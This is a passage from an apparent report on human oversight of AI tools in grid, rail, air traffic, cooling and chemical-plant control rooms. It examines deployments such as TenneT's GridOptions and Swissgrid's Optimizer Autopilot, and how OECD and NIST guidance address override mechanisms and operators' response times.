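GridOptions, the control-room tool mentioned earlier, helps operators at the Dutch transmission company TenneT relieve overloaded lines. Each evening, operators check whether the grid can carry the next day's forecast flows, and where it cannot, the tool suggests how to reconfigure substations. Working a day ahead gives them far more time than they would have with a line already at 105 per cent. *GridOptions Tool*, a 2024 paper by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covered nine substations in an area with many new solar parks. Operators could accept waiting about an hour for its results.

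The tool produces a set of plans, each of which fixes the arrangement of every substation for each step of the day. It works in five stages:

1. It calculates the line flows for every permitted arrangement, with the grid intact and with any one element out of service. A simplified form of the power-flow equations makes this fast enough.
2. It discards arrangements that overload a line and favours those that stay safe for many hours in a row.
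3. It joins the remaining arrangements into plans for the whole day. A plan's cost is a weighted sum of several objectives, such as low line loading and few switching actions. The tool draws many random sets of weights and finds the cheapest plans for each set.
4. It groups the plans by the substations they use and keeps the best few in each group, which leaves about 20 to 30.
5. It checks these in the full simulator that TenneT already uses and shows the results in a table.

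The tool does not recommend a single plan because the best plan depends on the weights, which are random. Suppose plan A keeps the peak loading at 92 per cent but takes four switching actions, while plan B allows 97 per cent and takes only one. If each switching action counts as much as one percentage point of loading, A scores 96 and B scores 98, so A is better because its score is lower. If each action counts as two points, A scores 100 and B scores 99, so B is better. No calculation can settle how much a switching action should count, and the operator may have information that was not available to the tool when it ran. The experiments with option sets described earlier also give some reason to expect that operators will rely on the tool less blindly than if it gave a single recommendation.

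TenneT's first deployment, however, used a fixed shortlist of plans rather than a new set each day. Calculating new plans daily took too long, and Viebahn and colleagues also expected unfamiliar plans every day to overload operators, who have to understand a plan thoroughly before they use it. Each day the tool tested the same plans against the new forecast, and the developers reviewed the list with operators from time to time, for example monthly. This makes checking easier, because an operator only has to judge whether a familiar plan suits tomorrow's flows. However, the list may lack the right plan for an unusual day.

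The developers report that simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent, but this figure does not show whether or how operators used the plans. The developers also warn that operators used to tools that identify problems will not automatically trust one that offers solutions. The 2014 meta-analysis placed the greatest danger to recovery at this same step, from analysing information to choosing actions.

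This version relied on search and optimisation, so "AI" is a generous label for it. Its developers mentioned machine learning only as a way to speed it up later. In 2025, Leyli-abadi and colleagues called it the first of its kind. One of those colleagues, Jan Viebahn of TenneT, also led the paper on the tool.

Later work has stayed close to this arrangement. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool covered an area of eight substations and that its computing time still limited it to day-ahead use. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, May 2026) again addresses day-ahead planning, with two new algorithms. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* reports that the first AI tools in transmission control rooms remain in assistance mode. NESO, the British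 system operator, found that tools for choosing switching actions were partially developed and operational at 13 transmission companies in Europe, Asia and the United States, but considered the technology to be at an early stage.

Operators' refusals can also improve such tools. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) presented operators with proposed arrangements and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. The researchers turned the answers into rules for the software. This should spare operators from repeatedly rejecting the same kind of plan, although the rules can only capture objections that operators raised when shown an example.

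### Deadlines for grids, trains and airspace

AI4REALNET, a research project with European Union and Swiss funding, studies decisions that operators have less time to make. Its partners include grid, rail and air traffic companies. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) sets out the project's plans for AI that learns together with operators and AI that acts under their supervision. The project tests ideas in simulated networks, so its use cases show what the companies want rather than what they have installed.

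For power grids, the companies want an assistant that recommends remedies for congestion in real time and learns from operators' feedback. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use a quantity that makes the time budget more precise:

last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

In the earlier example, the protection trips the line after 15 minutes. Switching takes 2 minutes, so the operator can decide on it as late as minute 13. Changing a power station's output takes 8 minutes, plus 2 for the operator to arrange it, so that decision must come by minute 5. The operator only finishes choosing at minute 8, when it is too late to use the power station and 5 minutes remain to decide on switching. A list ranked without regard to these times could put an option that no longer works at the top. Operators also need to know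 which equipment is in a waiting period after an earlier switching action.

The rail companies are exploring two arrangements for rescheduling trains after a disruption. In one, the AI detects the problem, chooses new routes or times and puts them into effect. Supervisors review its performance and adjust settings, such as which trains have priority and how long a delay must be before the system responds. In the other, people and the AI both propose changes and check each other's proposals. A supervisor in the first arrangement influences hundreds of later decisions by changing one setting, but may have no part in deciding what to do about a train waiting outside a station. After an accident or technical failure, that decision may have to be made within minutes.

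For air traffic, the project considers how supervisors split airspace into sectors that a controller can manage. Supervisors have no integrated support tool for this and combine information from several platforms. The proposed AI would predict when to split or merge sectors and either recommend a plan or implement it automatically. A poor plan could leave one controller with too many aircraft, so controllers would feel its effects before the supervisor who oversees the AI.

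Leyli-abadi and colleagues want such systems to help operators learn as well as decide. For example, the AI might let operators explore a problem themselves, ask for their own reasoning, or show them patterns in their past decisions. This would address Bainbridge's concern about operators losing practice, but it takes time and would have to happen well before the last moment to decide.

### From recommendation to control

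Within about two years, Google went from using AI to recommend data-centre cooling settings to letting it control them. Cooling equipment has many interacting settings, such as pump speeds and water temperatures. In 2016 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported that neural networks trained on past sensor readings could recommend settings that cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. Operators checked the recommendations and applied them by hand.

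In 2018 DeepMind announced that the AI was now controlling the cooling directly. It reported that following the recommendations had required too much effort and supervision from operators. Every five minutes, the new system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of many combinations of settings, and chose the one expected to use least energy within the safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked the instructions before applying them. DeepMind listed these safeguards:

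- the AI estimated its own uncertainty, and the system excluded actions in which it had low confidence;
- both the AI and the local control system checked each action against safety limits;
- software continuously monitored for breaches of those limits and switched to a neutral state if one occurred;
- the system kept checking the connection between the AI, which ran remotely, and the data centre;
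- conventional rules stood ready to run the cooling, with a smooth transfer to them;
- operators could override the AI or leave AI control at any time.

Most of the protections in Google's AI system for data centre cooling work without a person having to notice a problem. The operator's override is one of several, and the equipment has a tested way to run after an override, which Knight Capital and FirstEnergy lacked in different ways. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have allowed, giving up some savings for reliability. After some months of use, DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent.

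*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, reports smaller energy savings from experiments with a similar approach, about 9 and 13 per cent at two commercial facilities compared with conventional control. Different buildings and baselines could explain much of the gap between these and the earlier results. Energy savings measure the AI's ability to optimise and don't show how well operators would catch its mistakes.

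When electricity production and consumption depart from their schedules, Switzerland's transmission company, Swissgrid, has to order control energy, which is extra or reduced output that restores the balance. An operator in the control room used to decide how much to order and in which market. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* recounts that when Swissgrid introduced a tool for this task, developed from several master's theses, the control room was sceptical. Operators who had done the job for decades asked, "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?"

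Swissgrid's operators hardly used the tool, partly because it took so much time. The company brought interns into the control centre to help increase use of the tool, and then automated the task. Between January and May 2025 the tool became the Optimizer Autopilot, which forecasts the need for control energy, chooses the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. Operators regularly check and categorise the results.

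The project manager whom Steiner quotes says the common goal before the change was to make the usage rate as high as possible. Aiming for high usage is a reasonable way to get people to try a tool, but the usage rate is a poor measure of oversight, because an operator who accepts every recommendation scores better than one who rejects the bad ones. At both Google and Swissgrid, the burden of handling advice became an argument for removing the approval step. A company that wants to keep that step therefore has to make it quick enough for operators to complete during a busy shift.

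Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* describes operators as keeping an overview of the grid situation. This does not establish how quickly they could stop the autopilot, or whether they could still do the calculation themselves after a year without practice. The autopilot provides some slack by drawing first on a reserve that operators traditionally activated by hand and keeping the automatic reserve for critical situations. If it orders too little, the automatic reserve can make up the difference while enough of it remains.

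Swissgrid credits the autopilot with saving tens of millions of francs. Swissgrid (2026) reports that activations of secondary control energy, the automatic reserve, fell by 22 per cent between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, but attributes the fall only partly to the AI. The autopilot was not in full operation for all of the later period, and a policy of using the other reserve first would reduce activations of secondary control energy even if the total need stayed the same. The grid was also calmer. Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025) shows that the largest shortfall dropped from 1,400 megawatts in the first half of 2024 to 959 in the first half of 2025, although the average imbalance remained high. The meeting's agenda lists a talk called "Optimizer under Stress", so Swissgrid evidently also had difficulties to discuss with its partners.

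### Running a chemical plant

In early 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an AI control part of a chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. The AI, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, adjusted valves at a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. It had to keep the product within specification and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators had previously made these adjustments by hand because conventional automatic control could not manage them.

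ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, formally adopted the system in 2023 after about a year of use. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that several such AI controllers were working at a Saudi Aramco gas plant. These announcements are evidence that the AI can do the routine job, but much weaker evidence about rare errors. A controller that averaged one serious error a year would have a 91 per cent chance of running for 35 days without one, and a 37 per cent chance of running for a whole year without one.

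The plant's operators face an unusually clear case of Bainbridge's problem. They used to adjust the valves themselves because no automatic controller could. Unless the company makes the next generation of operators practise this task, they will have to take it over without ever having done it, and conventional control cannot do it for them.

Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, has published an account of an article on AI in drilling by researchers at the institute NORCE. In that account, Rodica Mihai, one of the researchers, favours handling such a takeover with a method called Safe Mode Management. When something unexpected happens, the drilling system moves into a temporary safe state instead of shutting down abruptly or handing everything to the operator at once. This gives the operator time to understand the situation before taking control.

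This splits the takeover into two steps and assigns the urgent one to the machine. It could help wherever equipment has a safe state that it can hold for several minutes. An overloaded line has no such state because it keeps heating up while the operator thinks. The equivalent on a grid would be a simple automatic action whose downsides are known, such as reducing some generation, to give the operator more time.

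The researchers illustrate the need for oversight with three imagined cases:

- A drilling system acts on uncertain data, and the driller sees too little of its reasoning to intervene in time.
- An AI controls the pressure in the well while an operator supervises, and the operator loses track because the display hides the basis for its decisions.
- A language model drafts a drilling plan with errors in it, and people use the plan without understanding the model's limits.

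Nobody observed these events, and the cases cannot show how often they would happen or how much the safe mode would help. Mihai also notes that systems from different suppliers may assess the same situation differently, and asks how to detect and flag such conflicts automatically. The Überlingen collision showed why a drilling company would also need a clear rule for which system to follow.

### Taking control from the pilot at the last moment

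Most of these systems act first and rely on a person as the backup. In the F-16 fighter, by contrast, the pilot flies and the automatic ground-collision avoidance system is the backup. The US Air Force began fielding this system, which uses no machine learning, in 2014.

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate on a target for too long. A warning is useless to an unconscious pilot and may come too late for a disoriented one. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system therefore takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

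Pilots would not accept a system that pulled the aircraft up during a deliberate low pass, and an unwanted pull-up could be dangerous. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started the escape manoeuvre now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map and a safety margin. It acts only when the escape path is about to stop clearing the ground.

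This timing gives the pilot every chance to act, and it also provides evidence about the pilot's condition. A pilot who knew about the danger would normally have pulled up by then, so one who hasn't probably cannot or does not see the need. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona, and the aircraft dived at high speed until the system recovered it. The pilot can override the system, which matters if the map or the aircraft's estimated position is wrong.

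The system acts at what AI4REALNET calls the last time to decide. A grid company could do the same by leaving an overload to the operator and having software apply a remedy only when the last effective one is about to become unavailable. Operators would stay in practice and keep track of the grid's state, and the software would step in if they missed the overload or were busy elsewhere.

But the F-16 has an escape manoeuvre that is nearly always right when the ground is close, whereas a switching action on a power grid may relieve one line and overload another. Waiting until the last moment then leaves no time for a second attempt. The principle therefore fits best where engineers have found a simple remedy for many situations, such as disconnecting a generator that feeds the overloaded line, and fits badly where the system has to search thousands of options each time.

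### What practitioners expect and how they approach the job

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about generative AI in software engineering. Nearly all agreed that a human in the loop is the present default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop. Eight are listed only as senior practitioners, and the other ten include architects, technical leads and a consultant. One worked for a renewable energy provider and another on underwater vehicles for energy companies, but none was interviewed as a control-room operator.

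The researchers chose interviewees partly through their own contacts and sought variety rather than a representative sample. The interviews show what a range of experienced people expect, but they cannot establish what share of companies plan the change or whether oversight will still work after it.

The consultant on underwater vehicles wanted people in the loop at first, with a smaller role for them as companies gain confidence in the system. But people also watch less closely after a long record without errors, so a company may remove the approval step because of a good record when its supervisors have become less ready to intervene. He also described engineers who gave a vehicle more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests, although its good record applied to the old version of the system. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered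 its automatic stop.

Interviewees also said that too few people were able to check AI output, and that the amount to check was growing faster than people's capacity to review it. One interviewee in financial analytics thought AI made senior engineers more productive and juniors, who could not yet judge its output, less effective. If companies then train fewer juniors, they will later lack the senior engineers needed to check AI output. Bainbridge feared the same loss of expertise in process plants.

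People may also misunderstand what overseeing involves. The grading workshops described earlier had 12 participants in four groups, two of computer science students and two mainly of psychology doctoral students. All had graded before. Faas and colleagues asked them to oversee the AI, but most began by regrading the answers themselves. One participant said this was because the answers were laid out like an ordinary exam, which brought back old habits.

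The groups then designed screens that would discourage this. Two left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. Others added reminders to stop after a set time, or sorted the answers so that people could start with those in which the AI's confidence was lowest. Some participants had felt bored or useless, and several groups wanted contact with colleagues doing the same job.

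A grid operator could make the same mistake by solving every overload from scratch to check the tool's list, which would use up the time the tool was meant to save. But nobody tested the paper prototypes from the workshops, so it is unclear whether these designs would help. Grading is also less urgent than running a grid, since a wrong grade can be corrected the next day. On a grid, removing the accept button would also remove the approval that a human-in-the-loop arrangement depends on. Some of the other ideas could transfer more easily. For example, if the AI's confidence reliably indicates which outputs are doubtful, sorting by confidence could help operators spend their few minutes on those.

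## The OECD's guidance on human oversight

The companies described so far mostly decided for themselves how much control to leave with their operators. Governments have also agreed on some common principles through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compare policies and negotiate standards.

The OECD's main text on human oversight is its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), last revised in May 2024. It is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. It also calls on organisations that deploy or operate AI, such as grid companies, to apply its principles.

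The Recommendation still matters to companies because lawmakers borrow from it. Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI (OECD, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act and NIST's risk framework adopt the Recommendation's definition of an AI system, refer to it or differ from it only slightly. The definition covers machines that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Both versions of the tool for the overloaded line, the recommender and the controller, plausibly fall under it, and the same principles apply to each.

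### Three provisions on oversight

Under the OECD's Principle 1.2, organisations should have safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", appropriate to the context and the state of the art. In 2024, the OECD added that these safeguards should also address misuse and use outside the system's intended purpose. For example, a grid company that used a day-ahead planning tool to relieve overloads in real time would be using it outside its intended purpose.

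Under Principle 1.3, organisations should explain what a system can and cannot do. Where feasible and useful, they should also give the people affected plain information about the data and logic behind an output, and those it harms should get enough information to challenge it. This suits someone refused a bank loan better than it suits a control room, because the principle sets no deadline for a challenge and an operator has to challenge a switching action before the protection trips the line. Residents who lose power can only challenge it afterwards.

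Principle 1.4 comes closest to addressing the operator's problem. If a system risks causing undue harm or behaves in an undesired way, mechanisms should exist, as appropriate, so that it can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The OECD also added this in 2024. On a grid, an operator may have minutes to override a switching action. Engineers may need weeks to repair the software and months to retire it, so a company that can only repair or retire a system has no real-time oversight.

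The principle does not specify who overrides the AI system. The OECD's background note refers to "human interaction", but an automatic cut-off could also satisfy the principle's wording. Allowing an automatic cut-off is the only reading that makes sense when a fall in frequency leaves three seconds to respond.

### Which answers change when the tool acts

The OECD (2022) also published a Framework for the Classification of AI Systems, a questionnaire that helps policymakers describe a system in its setting. It covers the people affected, the economic context, the data, the model, and the system's tasks and output. One question is about how autonomous the system's actions are and what role people play, and a separate one is about whether disrupting the system's function would affect essential services.

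There are four grades of action autonomy. A system with no autonomy cannot act on its output, which people can use or ignore. With low autonomy, it acts if a person agrees, and with medium autonomy, it acts unless a person vetoes the action. With high autonomy, it acts without human involvement. A controller that switches immediately while an operator watches is hard to place, because a veto would come too late but the operator is still involved. It seems closest to high autonomy.

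The table below applies some of the framework's questions to the overloaded-line tool. The answers are illustrative.

| Question | Recommender | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Which sector is it in? | Electricity | Electricity |
| How does it get its data? | From live grid measurements | From live grid measurements |
| Would a disruption of its function affect essential services? | Yes | Yes |
| How autonomous are its actions? | No autonomy | High, or medium if the operator can veto first |
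| Can users opt out or correct the output? | Yes, by ignoring the list | Only with a working stop command and a remedy still available |
| Which human tasks could it automate? | Searching for remedies | Searching, choosing and switching |

The first three answers stay the same, so a company that classified its software by sector and data would treat the two versions as one system. The last three answers change, and each change creates a new problem for the supervisor.

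The framework is also useful because it separates criticality from autonomy. The failure of FirstEnergy's alarm software contributed to the 2003 blackout, but the software took no action on the grid, so it would have counted as having no autonomy. A company that scrutinized only autonomous systems would have overlooked it.

Whether the system is critical depends on whether the question is about its function or the effect of its failure. Its function, relieving overloads, is essential in both versions. But if the recommender fails, operators can at first search for remedies by hand as they did before. After some years they may be out of practice, and the same failure could then put the supply at risk even though nobody has changed the software. The OECD expects classifications to change as systems evolve or spread, so a company should reclassify its system from time to time, and certainly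 before it turns a recommender into an autopilot as Swissgrid did.

The framework's main criteria do not include how fast a system acts or how long a person has to correct it. The framework also leaves out corporate governance and measures to reduce risk. It can therefore show a grid company where its oversight has to change, but not what oversight would be sufficient.

### Buying the tool in six steps

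The due diligence guidance, published in February 2026, is more practical. It is voluntary. It takes a six-step process that the OECD already recommends to multinational companies for finding and dealing with harm connected to their business, and adapts it to AI.

The OECD sorts companies into suppliers of inputs such as data and computing power, companies that develop, deploy or operate AI systems, and companies that use them. The most useful advice on oversight, including how to shut down a failing system quickly, is in the parts for developers and operators. The advice specifically for users is mostly about taking stock of their AI systems, questioning suppliers, consulting workers and testing. A grid company that buys a tool looks like a user, but the OECD says the groups overlap, and a grid company that adapts the tool to its own network and monitors it should probably read both parts.

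Suppose the company buys the recommender now and may let it act later. In step 1, it builds responsible conduct into its policies and management. It makes senior managers responsible for the tool, trains staff, sets limits on the risks it will tolerate, and plans for failures and for the tool's retirement. For example, the company might always require approval before software opens a line if one more fault could then cut off a city.

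Step 2 is to identify and assess possible harm. The OECD lists critical infrastructure among potentially high-risk uses, so this tool needs a thorough assessment. The company asks the supplier what risks it has found and how it has addressed them, and reviews how operators are supposed to use and oversee the output. It then ranks the risks by likelihood and severity, where severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. Needless overrides may be common and do little harm, while a wrong switching action that causes a blackout is rare but very harmful. The OECD expects a company to monitor both kinds of risk and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant.

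The assessment should also cover interactions with other AI systems, since two systems that are harmless alone can do damage together. This could happen if two neighbouring grid companies each had a controller that relieved its own lines by pushing current onto the other company's.

In step 3, the company stops, prevents or reduces the harm. The OECD suggests mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system quickly when it does not perform as intended. It also suggests a response plan, made before deployment, that settles:

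- which events trigger a response;
- who is on the response team and which decisions each person can make;
- how far decisions are automated or left to operators;
- how far people share authority, and how binding the procedures are.

A plan like this could set a clear rule in advance for whom to obey when two instructions conflict. The Tupolev crew at Überlingen had no such rule. The OECD also suggests deploying a system gradually as evidence about its risks emerges, which fits a company that starts with the recommender. If the company suspends the tool, it should test the tool extensively before bringing it back. Suspending the recommender only removes a list from the screen, but before suspending the controller, the company has to know what will relieve an overloaded line instead.

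In step 4, the company tracks whether its measures work. It could make the controller fail in the training simulator and time how long operators take to recover. The company would learn much more from this than from a usage rate like Swissgrid's.

Step 5 is to communicate, for example by publishing how the company responds to serious incidents and what the tool can and cannot do. The OECD allows companies to take confidentiality and security into account, and to give different audiences different information. A neighbouring grid company would need far more detail about a new controller than the public would, and would need it before the controller starts switching.

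Step 6 is remediation, in which a company that caused or contributed to harm tries to restore people to the position they would otherwise be in. The options include compensation, an apology and ending the use of the system. After a blackout, a grid company can pay a shop for spoiled food, but it can't bring back someone who died because their medical equipment stopped. Protecting people from the worst outcomes therefore depends almost entirely on the first five steps.

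The OECD also leans towards AI that advises. It wants companies to guide AI towards uses that supplement people's work "rather than automate it away". It bases this mainly on workers' interests, not on evidence about which arrangement is safer. This preference offers little help with tasks that people are too slow to do.

### What critics found missing

OECD Watch, whose members are civil society groups, spent two years lobbying for stronger text and was disappointed by the result. Its main complaint is that the guidance does not list and illustrate the wide range of harm that AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. It also objects that the OECD does not single out governments as users, and possible abusers, of AI. It wanted the OECD to state what other standards and laws lack, above all on consulting the people affected and on remedies. OECD Watch still calls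 the guidance useful for applying all six steps to AI and covering aspects that many other standards miss.

These objections are mostly about which kinds of harm the guidance names. A grid company already knows that it must avoid a blackout, but it struggles to work out how many operators it needs and how fast they must respond. Worked examples would help with that too. According to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, an Australian government notice, the OECD planned to launch an online tool in mid-2026 to help companies understand AI risk and compare national frameworks with the guidance. OECD Watch expects online models that apply the guidance to specific risks and groups of users. A model for control rooms could provide some of the missing guidance on staffing and response times.

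### AI agents

The OECD has also begun to study AI agents, which pursue goals by taking actions with some independence. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (OECD, 2026) compares existing definitions. An OECD blog post about it, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, distinguishes AI agents, which perceive and act on their surroundings to achieve specific goals, from agentic AI, which generally means several coordinated agents that divide up complex tasks and work on them for longer with minimal human supervision.

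On these definitions, the grid controller resembles a single agent. Several controllers that ran different regions and negotiated the use of the power lines connecting them would be closer to agentic AI. Their supervisor would have to follow the negotiation as well as the switching, because actions that were reasonable for each controller could together overload a line.

"Minimal human supervision" describes what such systems are built for, and does not mean that minimal supervision is enough. The blog post suggests that future work could classify systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. Such a classification would be useful for infrastructure, but the paper mainly clarifies terms. *Agentic AI Project*, an account of the work by the Japanese research institute NICT, describes a second strand on use cases and their implications.

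*Mind the Gap* (2026) surveys eleven laws and policy frameworks, including the OECD Recommendation, and argues that they overlook the design decisions that determine whether an agentic system causes harm. On a power grid, one such decision is whether the controller's commands go straight to the breakers or pass through a separate safety check first. The Recommendation includes a general call for safe systems but leaves that choice to the company.

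### Why there are no numbers

The OECD names most of the abilities an overseer needs. It says people should be able to understand and challenge a system's output, and to override the system or shut it down. But it sets no response times, staffing levels, or tests that a company's operators have to pass.

Two hypothetical companies run the controller on a line that will trip after 15 minutes. At both, the operator needs 5 minutes to notice and understand a bad switching action. At the first company, the operator can stop the controller and reverse the action by minute 7. At the second, the operator must first get a manager's permission, which takes 12 minutes, so the line trips while the operator is still waiting. Both companies have an override mechanism and a written procedure, but only the first can prevent the harm. Nothing in the OECD's texts would make the second company measure the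 delay.

There is still a good case for leaving out numerical limits. The Recommendation covers every sector, and even within one grid company the time available ranges from about three seconds when frequency falls to an hour or more when planning the next day. Any single limit would be impossible to meet for some tasks and far too lax for others. The OECD also wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and governments with different laws had to agree on it.

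Precise numbers can also be wrong. In Ohio in 2003, the 30 minutes that the industry's rules allowed turned out to be too long.

I think this justifies leaving out universal limits, but not measurement. The OECD could have asked each company to work out its own time budgets and show in realistic tests that its staff can intervene within them. This would suit both railways and power grids, and it would not go out of date when the software changed. The guidance comes close when it asks companies to monitor performance against agreed metrics, but those metrics are about the AI system, so a company could meet them all without ever timing its operators.

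## NIST's guidance on human oversight

NIST, the US standards institute, comes closer than the OECD to asking companies how fast they can respond when an AI system fails. It is part of the Commerce Department, and its advice on AI is voluntary for grid companies. NIST says it provides measurement science, testing guidance and standards, and brings together organisations with different views as a neutral party.

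The main text is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is voluntary and applies to any sector. It divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: the company sets policies and decides who is responsible for what.
- Map: it works out what the system is for, where its limits lie and whom it could harm.
- Measure: it tests the system before use and monitors it afterwards.
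- Manage: it decides what to do about the risks, including whether to use the system at all, and prepares for failures.

Each function contains numbered items, such as Govern 3.2, that describe a result and leave the method to the company. Companies may choose among the items, which NIST does not treat as a checklist. A grid company could therefore truthfully claim to use the framework without adopting any item on oversight. NIST also put off evaluating whether the framework is effective, so a company's use of it is not evidence that its operators would catch a bad switching action.

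### A revision in progress and a new name for AI

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. A notice above the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) says a revised version is in progress, but none seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

The revision could unintentionally affect the guidance on human oversight, because Govern 3.2, the item on human roles, is in a category about workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. The item does not mention diversity, so NIST could keep it, but might move or renumber it. A company that cites Govern 3.2 in a contract or procedure should quote the wording as well as the number.

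NIST's newer pages also use a different name for AI. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Trump's executive order of 29 September, directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies, and agencies need not revise older documents. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, but the order's term also covers a program that ranks switching actions. Anyone looking for federal guidance on such a program now has to search for both terms.

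### What the oversight items ask

The last two columns of this table apply NIST's main items on oversight to the overloaded line.

| Item | What NIST asks for | If the AI advises | If the AI acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 3.2 | Policies to "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations and oversight" | Who checks the list, and who may reject it? | Who is watching at each hour, and who may stop the controller? |
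| Map 2.2 | Documents on the system's "knowledge limits" and on how people may use and oversee its output | Which overloads or remedies can the list miss? | In which conditions should the controller not act? |
| Map 3.4 | Processes for "operator and practitioner proficiency with AI system performance and trustworthiness" | Can operators recognise a plausible bad recommendation? | Can they notice an error without an alarm, and run the grid without the controller? |
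| Map 3.5 | "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented" | Is there time to check the list in the busiest hour? | Can someone step in before the line trips? |
| Measure 2.6 | A system that "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits" | Does the screen show that the tool has failed, or only an empty list? | Does a simpler control mode take over that still relieves overloads? |
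| Manage 2.4 | Mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that misbehaves | Can operators find remedies by hand? | Can operators cut off its commands, and what then protects the line? |

Map 2.2 is easy to satisfy with documentation alone. The simulated grid controller described earlier left unannounced outages out of its forecasts, and one sentence in a manual would document that limit. An operator who knows the limit and sees a storm coming can immediately choose a more cautious action from a recommender's list. If the system is a controller, that knowledge is useful only if the operator can tell it about the storm, restrict what it may do or stop it.

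Assessing oversight processes is the most demanding part of Map 3.5. A company can easily define and document a rule that operators need a manager's permission to stop the controller, but only a test would reveal a 12-minute delay like the one in the earlier example. NIST leaves the company to choose the test and decide what counts as passing.

The grid company also needs a baseline for its operators' proficiency. NIST notes that managing the risks of AI that supports or replaces human work requires some baseline measurement, which is hard to establish because people and AI do tasks differently. The company should time its operators on a set of simulated overloads before it installs either version of the tool. If it waits until the controller has run for three years, the operators may already be out of practice, and the company can no longer find out how good they used to be.

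### Timing a failure and switching the system off

Under Measure 2.6, a company's safety metrics should reflect "response times for AI system failures". But NIST does not specify when to start or stop measuring, and this choice can greatly change the measured time.

Suppose the controller makes a bad switching action at 14:00, and the line it overloads will trip at 14:15. The operator notices at 14:07, stops the controller at 14:08 and relieves the line by another route at 14:14. The company could report any of three response times:

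- 1 minute, from noticing the error to stopping the controller;
- 8 minutes, from the error to stopping the controller;
- 14 minutes, from the error to a safe line.

Only the last figure can be compared with the 15 minutes available, and by that figure the operator had one minute to spare. The first figure makes the company look very well prepared.

A tool that advises needs a similar measurement, starting when the tool fails. At FirstEnergy in 2003, 88 minutes passed between the failure of the alarm software and an operator's report to the computer staff that nothing was updating. Most of the delay came before anyone in the control room knew there was a problem.

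NIST does not explain how "supersede", "disengage" and "deactivate" differ in Manage 2.4, but for a grid controller they could describe different actions. The company supersedes the controller by putting another method in charge, such as fixed rules or an operator. The operator disengages it by blocking its commands to the breakers while the software keeps running, and deactivates it by switching it off. Disengaging turns the controller into a recommender, which may be the best first step when its forecasts are still sound and it has only chosen badly. If its measurements are wrong, its advice will be too, and the operator would do better without it.

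All three leave the overload in place unless something else relieves it. In Manage 2.1, NIST asks companies to consider "viable non-AI alternative systems", mainly to reduce risk when choosing what to use. In a control room, the alternative also has to stay ready after the company has chosen AI, like Google's conventional cooling rules. In Govern 6.2, NIST also says companies should have contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI from outside suppliers. A grid company whose recommender runs on a supplier's server can manage without the list for an afternoon. If its controller runs there, the company needs its own equipment to take over the switching.

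### Configurations of people and AI

In an appendix on human-AI interaction, NIST describes arrangements that range from fully manual to fully autonomous. An AI system may make a decision itself, defer to a human expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. Some systems need no human oversight, and NIST gives the example of a model that improves video compression.

The recommender gives an additional opinion, and the controller decides by itself. A controller that acts on routine overloads but refers decisions to an expert when its confidence is low needs a rule for what happens if the expert does not answer, as the stalled Waymo cars showed. NIST's three examples omit the controller that acts unless someone vetoes it, but the OECD's grades of autonomy treat that case separately.

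NIST acknowledges that research had established little about arrangements for human oversight. It calls for further study of how much power and incentive people have to challenge AI output. It also suggests that companies could usefully collect data on how often and why people overrule deployed systems.

These data would be harder to interpret for the controller than for the version that makes recommendations. An operator who rejects a recommendation has looked at it, but one who leaves the controller's action alone may have agreed with it or not noticed it. A month without overrides might mean that the controller made no mistakes or that nobody was watching. Simulator sessions with planted errors would help the company find out which.

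To collect reasons without discouraging overrides, the company could let operators pick one from a short list after the overload ends, with no report to write.

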